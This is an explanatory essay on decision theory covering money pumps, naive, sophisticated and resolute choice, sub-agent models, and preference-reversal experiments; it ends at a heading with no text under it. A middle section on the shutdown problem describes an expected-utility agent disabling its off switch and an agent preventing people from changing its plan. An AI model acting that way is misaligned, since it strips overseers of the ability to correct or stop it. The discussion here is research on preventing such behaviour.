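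A person is *dynamically consistent* if, whenever she makes a plan and learns nothing unexpected, she still prefers to carry it out when the time comes. The hyperbolic discounter is not, and a dealer could profit from this. Suppose she holds a claim to the $50. Ten days ahead, the $100 is worth 2.6 more to her, so she pays a dollar to exchange her claim. Nine days later, the $50 is worth 5 more, so she pays another dollar to change back. She now has her original claim and two dollars less. The scheme works only if she doesn't foresee the second exchange, because otherwise she would not pay for the first.

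### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz drew attention to the difference between naive and sophisticated choosers. A *naive* chooser makes the plan that looks best today and assumes she will follow it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and makes the best plan she will actually carry out. Collins points out in *Sophisticated present bias* that the two can choose differently even if they are equally impatient, because they differ only in how they reason about the future.

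Suppose that ten days before the $50 is due, someone offers the woman a binding contract that pays $70 on the twelfth day instead. She values the contract at 70/13, or 5.4, compared with 7.1 for the $100 and 4.5 for the $50. If she is naive, she turns the contract down because she expects to wait for the $100, but then takes the $50 on the tenth day. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would take the $50, so she signs.

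Peter Hammond's 1976 example has the same structure. A man would like to try an addictive drug and then stop, but he will want to continue once he has tried it. He becomes an addict if he is naive and doesn't foresee this change, but never starts if he is sophisticated and does.

A *resolute* chooser turns the contract down, waits as planned and receives $100. Edward McClennen defended this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He and David Gauthier hold that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, even when it requires an act that doesn't serve them best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an odd consequence of this view in a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make her ill for a day but do no lasting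 harm. By the afternoon she either has the money or does not, so drinking the toxin would only make her ill. McClennen and Gauthier think she should still drink it if she did well to adopt the plan.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what a resolute agent wants when he has to carry out his plan. Suppose Alex resolves to refuse all three of the dealer's offers. At the third, he may still prefer the B to his C, in which case he acts against his own preference by refusing. If he now prefers the C, he no longer has the cyclic preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. Or his resolution may have made him unable to accept, but then he could bind himself at the start, which the original problem did not allow. Gustafsson also considers a resolute agent who values keeping to a plan for its own sake, and finds this irrational because the agent's reason for making the plan may no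 longer apply.

This is a strong objection if only the options still open to Alex should matter to his choice. Mark Machina denied in 1989 that only the remaining options matter. His best example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, so she should toss again. She refuses, because Abigail has already won fairly. The earlier toss seems a good reason to give Abigail the treat, even though it is over. It is less clear that a past resolution is the same kind of reason.

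Michael Bratman offers a more modest defence of sticking to plans, based on how a person will see the matter when the plan is over. The woman who takes the $50 will probably regret it by the thirteenth day, and Quinn's man will regret going on to 1,000. But someone who has received the million and not drunk the toxin has nothing to regret. Most people would separate the cases in the same way.

The contract was a commitment, and a sophisticated chooser often needs one because she expects to give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who always intends to start saving for retirement next month. She joins a scheme that takes the money from her pay, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Odysseus went further and had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens.

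A fine of more than $25 for taking the $50 would be enough to keep the woman waiting for the $100, since at the last moment the $50 is worth 25 more to her than the $100. She would agree to the fine ten days ahead, when it seems to cost her nothing, but not on the last day. She would even pay up to $2.60 for an arrangement that guaranteed the $100. Like Alex, she would be paying for something she could have had for free, and again the payment is sensible given what she expects of herself. An exponential discounter would never pay for such an arrangement.

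The economist Le Yaouanq defines naive people as those who underestimate how often they will depart from their plans, and sophisticated people as those who choose exactly the commitments they need. Sophistication may be rare. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that recorded both how people chose and how they valued the decisions in front of them. Slightly more participants were naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. This is a reason to be cautious about arguments that assume people reason backward, at least as descriptions of what people do.

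### Describing outcomes more finely

Alex could also reply that the dealer has misdescribed his options. Alex may care about more than which computer and how much money he has. If having a C after paying a dollar for nothing is worse for him than simply having a C and $99, he can refuse the first offer and keep the rest of his preferences.

Some redescriptions of this kind are clearly fair. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering if the only alternative were to stay at home. These preferences look circular but are not, because he is ranking four outcomes. He would feel like a coward if he stayed at home when the alternative was mountaineering, but not when it was Rome. The mother likewise distinguishes between Abigail getting the treat and Abigail getting it after winning a toss.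 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a theorist can excuse Allais's choices by adding regret to one of the $0 outcomes. An outcome can also include the agent's present need, as when the sandwich is worth more to someone who is hungrier.

But a theorist can use the same device to excuse any series of choices. If outcomes may include everything that happened on the way to them, the theorist can assign a utility of 1 to the exact history in which Alex makes his three trades and ends with $97, and 0 to every other history. On that description, nobody has exploited Alex, because he got what he wanted most.

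The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point against a popular argument that a sufficiently capable AI system would avoid money pumps, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in a single-minded and possibly dangerous way. His *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* objects to the last step. A robot that only twitches is perfectly represented by a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch and 0 to any other movement, yet nobody would say that it pursues a goal in the worrying sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might rate that history above all others.

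*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also resists Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, though the "force" in her title is weaker than an implication. An agent that keeps losing things it cares about has a reason to correct whatever makes it lose them, so agents that can change themselves may become more coherent over time. But this assumes that the agent already cares about something it can lose, and the twitching robot loses nothing by twitching.

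The most convincing reply to Shah is to fix which outcomes matter before looking at the behaviour. If Alex cares only about the type of computer he owns and how many dollars he has, and always prefers more dollars, no utility function can represent him paying $3 to end up with a C. Coherence then excludes most patterns of choice. Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of ten options and is never indifferent. It makes 45 choices, and there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways to make them. Only about 3.6 million of these (one in ten million) fit a ranking of the ten options. But if "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" count as different outcomes, no two choices have an outcome in common, and all 35 trillion patterns are coherent.

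Even with the outcomes fixed, an observer has to know that the agent prefers some to others, because an agent that is indifferent between all of them can do anything without being incoherent. Shah could reasonably say that predictions of what an AI system will do depend mostly on these further assumptions, and that seems right. Coherence becomes informative once someone has a well-supported idea of what the agent cares about, but that idea has to come from other evidence.

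To settle which descriptions are fair, Gustafsson proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He thinks rationality requires indifference between having paid for nothing and merely having a dollar less, since the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. This blocks Alex's excuse, but it makes the theory depend on judgements about what a person may reasonably care about, which the axioms do not provide. People who think it is reasonable to avoid regret will not accept his verdict on Allais's choices either.

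For some reversals, the agent's own behaviour helps to settle whether her preferences have really changed. If outcomes include the delay, $50 today and $50 in ten days are different outcomes, and a hyperbolic discounter ranks every combination of amount and delay the same way every day. On this description her utility function is stable and she never reverses. But if she pays ten days ahead to stop herself from taking the $50, she regards her later choice as a departure from what she wants, not as the satisfaction of a different preference with an equal claim. On the last day she may try to get out of the arrangement, and that behaviour is evidence for the description on which she never reverses.

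## Agents modelled as several sub-agents

The woman who pays ten days ahead to stop herself from taking the $50 treats her later self almost as another person. Some theorists similarly model an agent as a group of *sub-agents*, each with coherent preferences. A sub-agent may stand for one motive, such as hunger, or for the person at a particular time. The group can still choose incoherently, and the kind of incoherence depends on the rule that turns the sub-agents' preferences into a choice.

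### Majorities and turns

Suppose the woman by the pool has three motives. She wants company, and her friends are in the pool, a few strangers are in the café and nobody is at home. She wants to be warm, which favours the coffee, then home, then the swim. She also wants to save time, which favours going home, then the swim, then the coffee, because the café has a long queue. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give scores that fit this pattern:

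| | Company | Warmth | Saving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Home | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each motive ranks the options consistently, but deciding by majority produces a cycle. The swim beats the coffee, the coffee beats going home, and going home beats the swim, each time by two motives to one. A dealer could therefore use the cyclic money pump on her. Her choice also depends on the order in which she considers the options. If she compares any two and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, much as Hobbes defines the will as the last appetite in deliberation.

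Now suppose that the motives alternate, with one selected at random to determine each choice. She then picks the swim over the coffee, the coffee over home, and home over the swim, each two times in three. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although every choice comes from a transitive ranking.

Such turn-taking cannot explain every pattern of circular choices. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so under any mixture of such rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. If the woman made each of these choices 80 per cent of the time, the total would be 2.4, which no such mixture could produce. Researchers can use this limit to check whether a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced recorded choices, including those of language models.

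Turn-taking can lose the woman money even when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose a dealer repeatedly offers to swap her swim for a coffee, or her coffee for a swim, for a dollar, and each motive would pay that to get the one it prefers. She pays one time in three when she holds the swim and two times in three when she holds the coffee. In the long run the dealer collects a dollar on four offers out of nine, because each motive pays to undo another's swap.

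Cailloux and Destercke also describe a rule that combines a majority with a veto. An option counts as at least as good as another if it scores at least as well on two of the three criteria, unless it falls short by 2 or more points on the third. Applied to the table, this rule removes the circle. The swim no longer beats the coffee, because it is 2 points colder, and the other two majorities fail in the same way. However, the woman now has no preference between any two of her options.

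### Committees with vetoes

The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in 2019 that a group in which every member has a veto can avoid waste, even though no utility function represents its choices. His main example was a financial market, where nobody accepts a trade that leaves them worse off. He concluded that any agent that has incomplete preferences but cannot be exploited behaves like a committee of utility maximisers. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) restates this argument and rejects part of it.

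Consider a man with one sub-agent that cares about money and another that cares about leisure. He can have three jobs:

| Job | Money | Leisure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| A-minus | 2 | 0 |

He changes jobs only if neither sub-agent objects. The money sub-agent vetoes a move from job A to job B, and the leisure sub-agent vetoes a move from B to A. He therefore keeps whichever job he started with, and two men with the same motives can stay in different jobs permanently. He has a preferential gap between A and B, since improving B to (1.2, 3.2) would not persuade the money sub-agent to give up A. Both sub-agents prefer A to A-minus, but he has another gap between B and A-minus.

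Someone who treats a gap in his preferences as permission to swap can end up worse off. He might give up A for B, since he does not prefer A, and later give up B for A-minus, since he does not prefer B. He has then lost a point of money and a point of leisure and gained nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997. The committee avoids it because the money sub-agent blocks the move from A to B, and if the committee did reach B, the leisure sub-agent would block the move to A-minus.

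The veto only works if the man already has a job to keep. If he is unemployed and has to choose between A and B, each sub-agent would reject the other's favourite, and the rule does not determine what he should do.

### A rule for agents with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different safeguard, which doesn't depend on the agent's current position. An agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it likes less than that option. The man may still move from A to B, but he must then refuse A-minus.

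Thornley uses this rule against a common claim in AI safety, that theorems show an agent will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own lights if it doesn't maximise expected utility. He finds that none of the theorems people cite proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not address losses. The Complete Class Theorem does concern strategies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining argument is the money pump, and in Chang's version the man's preferences allow him to take the losing path but never require it.

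The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows the offers in advance and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the rule did make the man act against his preferences. After turning down A, he would have to choose between an option the rule forbids because it is worse than A and another that is worse than the forbidden one. Since his preferences are transitive, both options would be worse than A, so he would not have turned down A if he had known they were coming. An agent that receives an unexpected offer may lose something, but Thornley replies that the fault then lies in its knowledge, not its preferences.

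The man who always takes B over A-minus does so only because he once turned down A. If he had never been offered A, he could take either, so he has not simply acquired a preference for B. His behaviour depends on his history, as Machina's mother's does when she refuses to toss the coin again. Gustafsson thinks rationality forbids this kind of dependence.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the idea into a general rule for choosing plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not worse than another currently acceptable plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this rule protects an agent against losses that its preferences merely permit, as well as those they force. The result holds for sophisticated choosers even when outcomes are uncertain, and for naive choosers as long as the chance of an event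 does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

The rule may also gradually close gaps in the agent's preferences, so that the agent acts more as if they were complete. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and shows that it stops before every gap is closed. In the cases without chance events that he analyses, it happens only when options appear that the agent had not foreseen. If the man expected only A and B, chose B, and was then unexpectedly offered A-minus, he would have to refuse it, although he has no preference between A-minus and B. The options fall into classes whose members the agent can compare, here A and A-minus in one class and B in the other, and the gap between the best options of each class remains.

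### The case for completing preferences

Wentworth and Lorell accept that a committee with vetoes may avoid losses, but argue that it also misses gains. Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share. John scores pepperoni 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1, and David scores anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have a mushroom pizza and can get pepperoni only by first exchanging mushroom for anchovy, John vetoes that exchange and they are stuck with mushroom. Both would do better if John gave up his veto on that exchange and David gave up his on the exchange of anchovy for pepperoni.

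This bargain needs adjusting when one exchange is available more often than the other. Suppose that on 50 of 200 evenings they start with mushroom and can make one swap, for anchovy. On the other 150, they start with anchovy and can make one swap, for pepperoni.

| | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 250 | 500 |
| Both give them up | 500 | 450 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/3 | 300 on average | 550 on average |

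If both simply give up their vetoes, David loses. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have them randomise when they sign the contract, choosing the probability so that they eat anchovy as often as before. On average, 50 evenings of mushroom become 50 evenings of pepperoni, and each gains 50 points. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such bargains are available whenever preferences have gaps like the man's, so an agent made of sub-agents has a reason to keep bargaining until a utility function can represent its preferences.

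The bargain has to be binding, however, because whatever the result of the draw, one of them would like to go back on it. If David has to give up his veto, he ends with 450, and if he keeps it, John ends with 200. In each case, that is less than the loser would have had without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell note that their argument assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

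Both sides seem to be right about the agents they describe. Thornley and Petersen show that an agent can plan ahead, keep the gaps in its preferences and avoid sure losses. Wentworth and Lorell show that a committee that votes on each exchange separately will miss gains that a contract could secure. An agent that followed Petersen's rule and could choose among randomised plans would not keep both vetoes for 200 evenings, because another plan is better by both John's and David's scores. It would therefore get the same gain without a contract.

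Wentworth and Petersen still dispute whether an agent committed to such a plan has completed its preferences. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the rule moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that several plans were acceptable when the agent chose, and that it might pick another if it faced the same choice again. This is a fair point about what the agent prefers, but people affected by the agent may care more about what it does after it has picked.

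### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to stop artificial agents from resisting shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he looks for preferences that keep agents useful and also let people turn them off. Complete preferences make this difficult because an agent that is indifferent between a short and a long working life will prefer whichever one is slightly improved, which gives it a reason to seek shutdown or prevent it.

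*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between "trajectories", or possible lives, of the same length. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has an even chance of a short life with 10 paperclips or a long one with 100. If it spends effort disabling the switch, it makes one paperclip fewer in either case, but the chance of a long life rises to 99 per cent. An ordinary maximiser compares 55 expected paperclips with 98.1 and disables the switch. Thornley's agent compares 10 with 9 for the short life and 100 with 99 for the long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

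Wentworth models this agent as a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time. Each member cares only about what happens if the agent is shut down at that member's time, and in the example every member objects to the effort wasted on resistance. The argument works only if resistance takes some effort, however little, because otherwise no member has a reason to object.

Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between two options when it chooses between them at random. To train such an agent, he gives lower rewards for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and keeps the agent from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before. The agent then earns the most reward by varying its choices at random. He answers the money pump with resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan. He argues that engineers only need agents that can stick to a plan, even if doing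 so is irrational in Gustafsson's sense.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which a robot that aims to satisfy human preferences can block its own shutdown, cause it, or defer to a person.

Wentworth and Lorell think that their argument defeats the proposal unless someone finds a way around it. Wentworth particularly fears that the agent will choose at the start between a plan in which people press the button and one in which they don't, and will then prevent anyone from changing the result. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to make an agent safe to turn off, and says that Thornley's further conditions are also needed.

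*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions whether Thornley's proposal is needed. Thornley's theorem about agents with complete preferences assumes that they don't care whether they have tampered with the shutdown button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which prefers to keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing would be harmful. But Thornley intends his proposal as a last defence for agents that have not learned to do what people want, and Thorstad's reply helps only if they have at least partly learned to.

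His objection that the method makes agents less useful is harder to answer. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents by Thornley's method in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game. The agents chose the game's length almost evenly at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for that length. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 100. Thornley's agent collects 50.5 on average, yet it gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the researchers compare it only with the best possible play in a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. With two lengths and even odds, the agent never loses more than half of the coins on average, but that would be a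 large loss for a machine whose job depends on staying in working order.

### A fixed exchange rate

A simpler way to combine sub-agents is to add up their utilities with fixed weights. If the man weights money at 0.6 and leisure at 0.4, job A is worth 2.2, B is worth 1.8 and A-minus is worth 1.2. With equal weights, A and B are worth 2 each and A-minus is worth 1, so he really is indifferent between A and B. The woman's circular preferences become a three-way tie, since each of her options scores 3 in total. A weighted sum is itself a utility function, so the combined preferences have no cycles or gaps and don't depend on the starting point.

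However, someone has to set the exchange rate, because the unit of each sub-agent's utility scale is arbitrary. If a theorist multiplies all the money scores by ten, the money sub-agent's preferences stay the same, but A now beats B by 31 to 13 when the weights are equal. The man therefore cannot work out from the sub-agents' preferences how much leisure a given amount of money is worth.

With a fixed rate, enough of one thing also makes up for any shortage of another. A job that scores 12 for money and −6 for leisure, because it leaves no time to sleep, averages 3 and beats both A and B. A veto would have protected the man from it. The foraging agent that earned reward only while all its stores were above half full had similar protection.

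A weighted sum of sub-agents' expected utilities also cannot represent a preference for fairness. In Machina's example, a mother can give a treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss a coin, and she prefers to toss. Suppose each child is a sub-agent that scores 1 for getting the treat and 0 for going without. With equal weights, all three options are worth 0.5. No weighting makes the toss better than both outright gifts, because its value always lies between theirs or equals both.

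### Bargaining with later selves

When the sub-agents are the same person at different times, each has complete control for a while and then hands over to the next, so they can't vote together. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), describes self-control as bargaining between these successive selves. Hyperbolic discounting gives them partly conflicting interests, and none can hold the others to an agreement.

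The woman choosing between $50 and $100 three days later prefers the $50 when it is only a day away. But suppose the same choice comes round every ten days, and she considers today's choice together with the next three. With the same hyperbolic discounting, her present self values the possible series as follows:

| | She waits the next three times | She takes the $50 the next three times |
|---|---|---|
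| She waits today | 33.5 | 28.0 |
| She takes the $50 today | 38.5 | 33.0 |

If today's choice sets the pattern for the rest, waiting is better, by 33.5 to 33.0. The $50 loses its advantage because three of the four choices are still far enough away for her to prefer the $100. Ainslie uses the term "personal rule" for a resolution to treat such choices as a series.

Her present self would still gain 5 by taking the $50 today, whatever her later selves do. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Ainslie thinks that people cooperate with their later selves because they read each choice as a sign of what they will do next time. If she gives in today, she loses confidence that she will wait in ten days, and that confidence was one of her reasons to wait now. Like the man in Damascus,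 she uses her own leaning as evidence. A causal decision theorist will object that evidence alone does not make waiting worthwhile. The objection fails if her later selves look back at her record and give up when they find a lapse, because today's choice then affects theirs.

The bargain is fragile because it depends on there being future choices that she still cares about. If she knows which choice is the last, she will take the $50 then, and reasoning backward from that choice can undo the earlier cooperation too. The bargain can also fail if she decides that today is an exception, because it is her birthday or she has a cold. An exception lets her have the $50 without expecting to give in next time, so her present self has a strong reason to find one. Ainslie therefore thinks that rules with a clear boundary, such as never drinking, are easier to keep than rules that require judgement,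 such as drinking moderately. But a person following a clear rule may fear that any exception will destroy her resolve, and so refuse even exceptions that would do her good.

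## Experiments in which people reverse their preferences

Like the imaginary woman by the pool, who chooses the swim but puts a higher price on the coffee, real people sometimes choose one bet but put a higher price on another. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) offered people a *safe bet*, with an 8/9 chance of winning $4, and a *long shot*, with a 1/9 chance of winning $40. Of the participants, 71 per cent chose the safe bet and 67 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, so at least 38 per cent must have done both.

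### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had predicted this pattern almost twenty years earlier. They had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices people put on bets depended mainly on the amounts of money. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they therefore paired safe bets with long shots of roughly the same expected value. Participants first chose a bet from each pair and later priced every bet separately.

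| Participants | Task | Of those choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

People ask more for a bet they own than they would pay for one they don't. In the first experiment, selling prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below it. The second experiment used buying prices, which were lower, and this probably explains why it produced fewer of the predicted reversals.

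In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. They tested each student alone, asked every question three times, and reminded him of his earlier answers before he gave a final one. To give him a reason to price the bets honestly, they drew a counteroffer with a roulette wheel. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the counteroffer. Otherwise he played the bet. Pricing a bet above what it was worth to him could only make him keep it when he would rather sell, and pricing it below could only make him sell it when he would rather keep it. Eleven of the 14 students still reversed in the predicted direction at least once.

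Random mistakes cannot explain these results either. Suppose a participant has a single true preference between the two bets and sometimes reports the opposite by accident. Let p be the chance that he truly prefers the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic allowed mistakes to be more common in one task than in the other, and calculated the value of p(1 − p) needed to produce each set of results. The values were between 0.27 and 0.32. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits, whatever the error rates.

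They proposed that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for everything else, but not by enough. The safe bet needs only a small reduction and the long shot needs a large one, so she overprices the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment supports this account, because the size of the prizes affected people's prices but not their choices. The possible losses affected their choices but not which bet they priced higher. Participants chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot risked the larger loss, and 34 per cent of the time when the safe bet did.

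Afterwards, the experimenters tried to talk the eleven students out of their reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic include the transcript of an interview with one student, who had three times chosen a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. A dealer could sell him the long shot for 550, exchange it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400, gaining 150 points each round. Six of the students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about a money pump of this kind. Two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they felt.

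### Attempts to explain the reversals away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from poor experiments. If it was real, it threatened an assumption that much of economics relies on, that people have one ranking of their options. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they write that they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tied participants' pay to their decisions and tried to remove other possible causes, such as confusion about the task. The reversals persisted, and seemed even stronger when real money was at stake, though later researchers have questioned the measure used for that comparison.

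In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their experiment outside the university, with customers of a Las Vegas casino who had plenty of practice with bets and played for their own money. The customers also reversed their preferences, even when the bets were unfavourable.

A person who chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher may have circular preferences, or she may have named a price that does not match what she prefers. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished these explanations by adding a sure sum of money to the options. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $9. The experimenter also asks her to choose between each bet and a guaranteed $5.

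| $5 or the long shot? | $5 or the safe bet? | What explains the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | She priced the long shot too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She priced the safe bet too low |
| $5 | Safe bet | She did both |
| Long shot | $5 | Her preferences are circular |

In the last case, she prefers the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Only about one reversal in ten was of this kind. In about two-thirds of reversals, the participant had overpriced the long shot. For most people who reverse, then, a utility function can represent all three choices but not the price they gave.

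The experiment shows that most people's choices agree with each other, but it doesn't show that choices reveal what people really want and that prices distort it. Choices can be distorted too, since people may give too much weight to the chance of winning when they compare two bets. So a person who changed her choice to match her prices wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake.

Economists also objected to the roulette wheel. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out in 1987 that the random counteroffer turns a priced bet into a more complicated lottery. If a person violates independence, as many people do with Allais's tickets, the best price for her to name may differ from the value she puts on the bet. Her reversal could then come from consistent preferences that violate expected utility theory. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by using the prices only to rank the bets. A participant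 would play either the bet she had chosen from a pair or the bet she had priced higher, so she had no reason to rank them differently in the two tasks, but people still reversed their preferences.

Experience can make reversals less common, as Collins and James (2015) note of Cox and Grether's 1996 work. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals have gone about equally often in both directions, as random mistakes would. Collins and James attribute reversals to a combination of random choice and the way experimenters ask the question, which seems the most plausible view. Random choice explains why some people reverse in the unexpected direction, but something about naming a price has to explain why so many more reverse in the expected one.

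### Circular choices and changing preferences

Circular preferences explain few of the reversals between choices and prices, but Tversky had already set out to produce them in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using five gambles, A to E. A gave a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so E gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw each chance as a black sector on a disc, without a number. The sectors for neighbouring gambles looked much alike, so Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize and to notice the difference in chances only when they compared gambles far apart in the series.

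Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and invited back the eight whose choices followed this pattern. Over five weeks, each chose between every pair 20 times. The first participant chose A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 85 per cent, C over D 80 per cent and D over E 85 per cent, but chose E over A 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity somewhere, and Tversky judged five of the six violations too large to be due to chance. One participant described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had, but did not think it would make his choices circular.

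In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants, whom Tversky described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He picked the 15 students who followed the expected pattern and designed a new set of five applicants for each, based on that student's threshold for noticing a difference in ability. In their new choices, about 31 per cent of the triples of applicants were circular, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected if the students had chosen inconsistently but had transitive preferences. None of the 15 had realised that their choices were circular, and a few emphatically denied that they could be.

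Circular choices do not require people to ignore small differences. Tversky proved that they can also arise when someone considers every attribute but does not count differences in proportion to their size. Suppose that an employer is comparing three job applicants:

| | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 6 |
| Bea | 3 | 4 |
| Cat | 4 | 2 |

The employer scores a difference in experience as twice its size and a difference in intelligence as three times its square. Ann beats Bea by 4 to 3, and Bea beats Cat by the same margin. But Cat beats Ann by 12 to 8, because the gap in intelligence between them is twice as large and so counts four times as much. The employer uses all the information he has, and each of his comparisons seems reasonable.

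The main objection to Tversky's conclusion is that he treated changes of mind as errors around a fixed preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that a person may have a different but transitive ranking each time she chooses. Her choices can then form a cycle, like those of the woman by the pool whose motives alternate, but the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A cannot add up to more than 2.

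Tversky's first participant chose A over C 70 per cent of the time, C over E 60 per cent and E over A 85 per cent. These proportions add up to 2.15, which is above the limit of 2, but with 20 choices for each pair the total has a standard error of about 0.17, so this triple is only weak evidence of circular preferences. Two other participants have triples that reach 2.35, more than two standard errors above the limit. Some excess of this size is expected by chance in the most extreme of 80 triples, but those two fit the varying-preference account less well.

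Regenwetter and colleagues report that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found a separate fault in Tversky's statistics. With the correct test, only one of his participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. A later Bayesian analysis again favoured Tversky's conclusion, though it did not consider models of changing transitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 sets of choices by groups of people, many from studies designed to produce circular preferences. Only 12 sets fell outside the limits for a mixture of transitive rankings, and only 4 did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

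Group data can fit a mixture of transitive rankings even if every participant has circular preferences. If half of the participants had circular preferences in one direction and half in the other, the group would choose each option in a pair half of the time, and such a mixture would fit perfectly. Regenwetter and colleagues have a different reason for putting more weight on repeated choices by the same person, which is that people in some of the group studies may not have chosen independently of one another. They are right that Tversky did not prove that anyone's preferences were circular at a single moment, but data that pass their test could still come from people with circular preferences.

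Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications agreed with Tversky, but more recent work casts doubt on the evidence for intransitive preferences. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) trace part of the controversy to Tversky's failure to allow for each participant having her own true ranking. Tversky had designed his gambles using a rule in which people ignore small differences on the most important attribute. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of this rule and found that few people's choices fitted any version of it.

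### Reversals caused by a third option

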